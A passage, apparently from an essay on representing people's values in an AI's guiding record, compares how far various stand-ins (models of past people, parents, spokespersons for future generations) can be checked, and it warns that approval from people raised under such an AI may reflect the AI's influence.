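| Parents of children aged about seven and over | Yes, by asking the children | Yes |
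| Model of people who died since the 1930s | Partly, against old polls | Only if new evidence turns up |
| Model of earlier writers | Partly, against writing kept out of its training | Only if new evidence turns up |
| Parents of infants | No | Only by asking the older child or adult |
| Spokesperson for people not yet born | No | Only once they have grown up under the record |
| Anyone speaking for people who left no writing, or who will never exist | No | Never |

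The best-tested stand-ins are for people whom a project could ask directly, and they have done poorly enough that the project should usually ask the people themselves. Imitations may still be useful for trying out a questionnaire before interviewers take it to a village.

Future people can check what a spokesperson said for them only once they are alive, which is too late. Their judgment would also be biased, because people who grow up with an AI guided by the record may come to approve of whatever values it contains. Their agreement would then be evidence of the AI's influence as much as of the spokesperson's insight.
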